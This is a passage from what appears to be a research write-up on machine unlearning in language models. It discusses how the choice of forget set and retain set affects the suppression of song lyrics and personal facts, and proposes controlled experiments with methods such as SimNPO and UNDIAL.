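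The common part must also be absent from the material the model should keep. If $c$ mostly reflects what song lyrics look like in general, training on a few songs will suppress everybody else's songs as well as the rest of the requested list. In the related setting where data is deleted before retraining, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) shows theoretically that deleting the examples least like the retained data moves a model away from an unwanted domain with fewer deletions than deleting at random. A curator for songs could likewise favour passages distinctive to the requested work.

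The formula describes one small step of gradient ascent. RMU's single random target probably helps the forgetting spread further, so the explanation may fit some methods better than others.

### Separating the text from the training

CleanSlate could answer most of the remaining questions with a few more runs. Researchers would run SimNPO and UNDIAL on four forget sets of equal size: windows from the search, windows from the official text, only the windows the model can recite, and a small random sample of those. Every run would have the same number of updates. The retain set would include songs by other artists as well as encyclopedia text, and researchers would hold back a separate group of songs for testing.

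They would then compare the sets at the same level of suppression, over several runs, and report how far the probability of each passage fell and whether it crossed 0.001. Tests on omitted verses of the same song, other songs by the same artist and unrelated songs would show how far forgetting spreads. If adding songs to the retain set kept the model from forgetting other songs, the damage in CleanSlate would be mainly due to its retain set. If the model still forgot other songs when it trained only on passages it had memorized, better searching would not help, and developers would need an unlearning method that can distinguish one song from another.

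Experiments on personal information should vary the sample size separately from the subject. Researchers could build forget sets from 5%, 25% and 100% of the facts about each of several people, and from the same shares of the articles on several scientific fields, then test only on what they left out. They would also need a model small enough to retrain without either the material in the forget set or the material left out of it, since some correct answers may come from guessing or from other sources.
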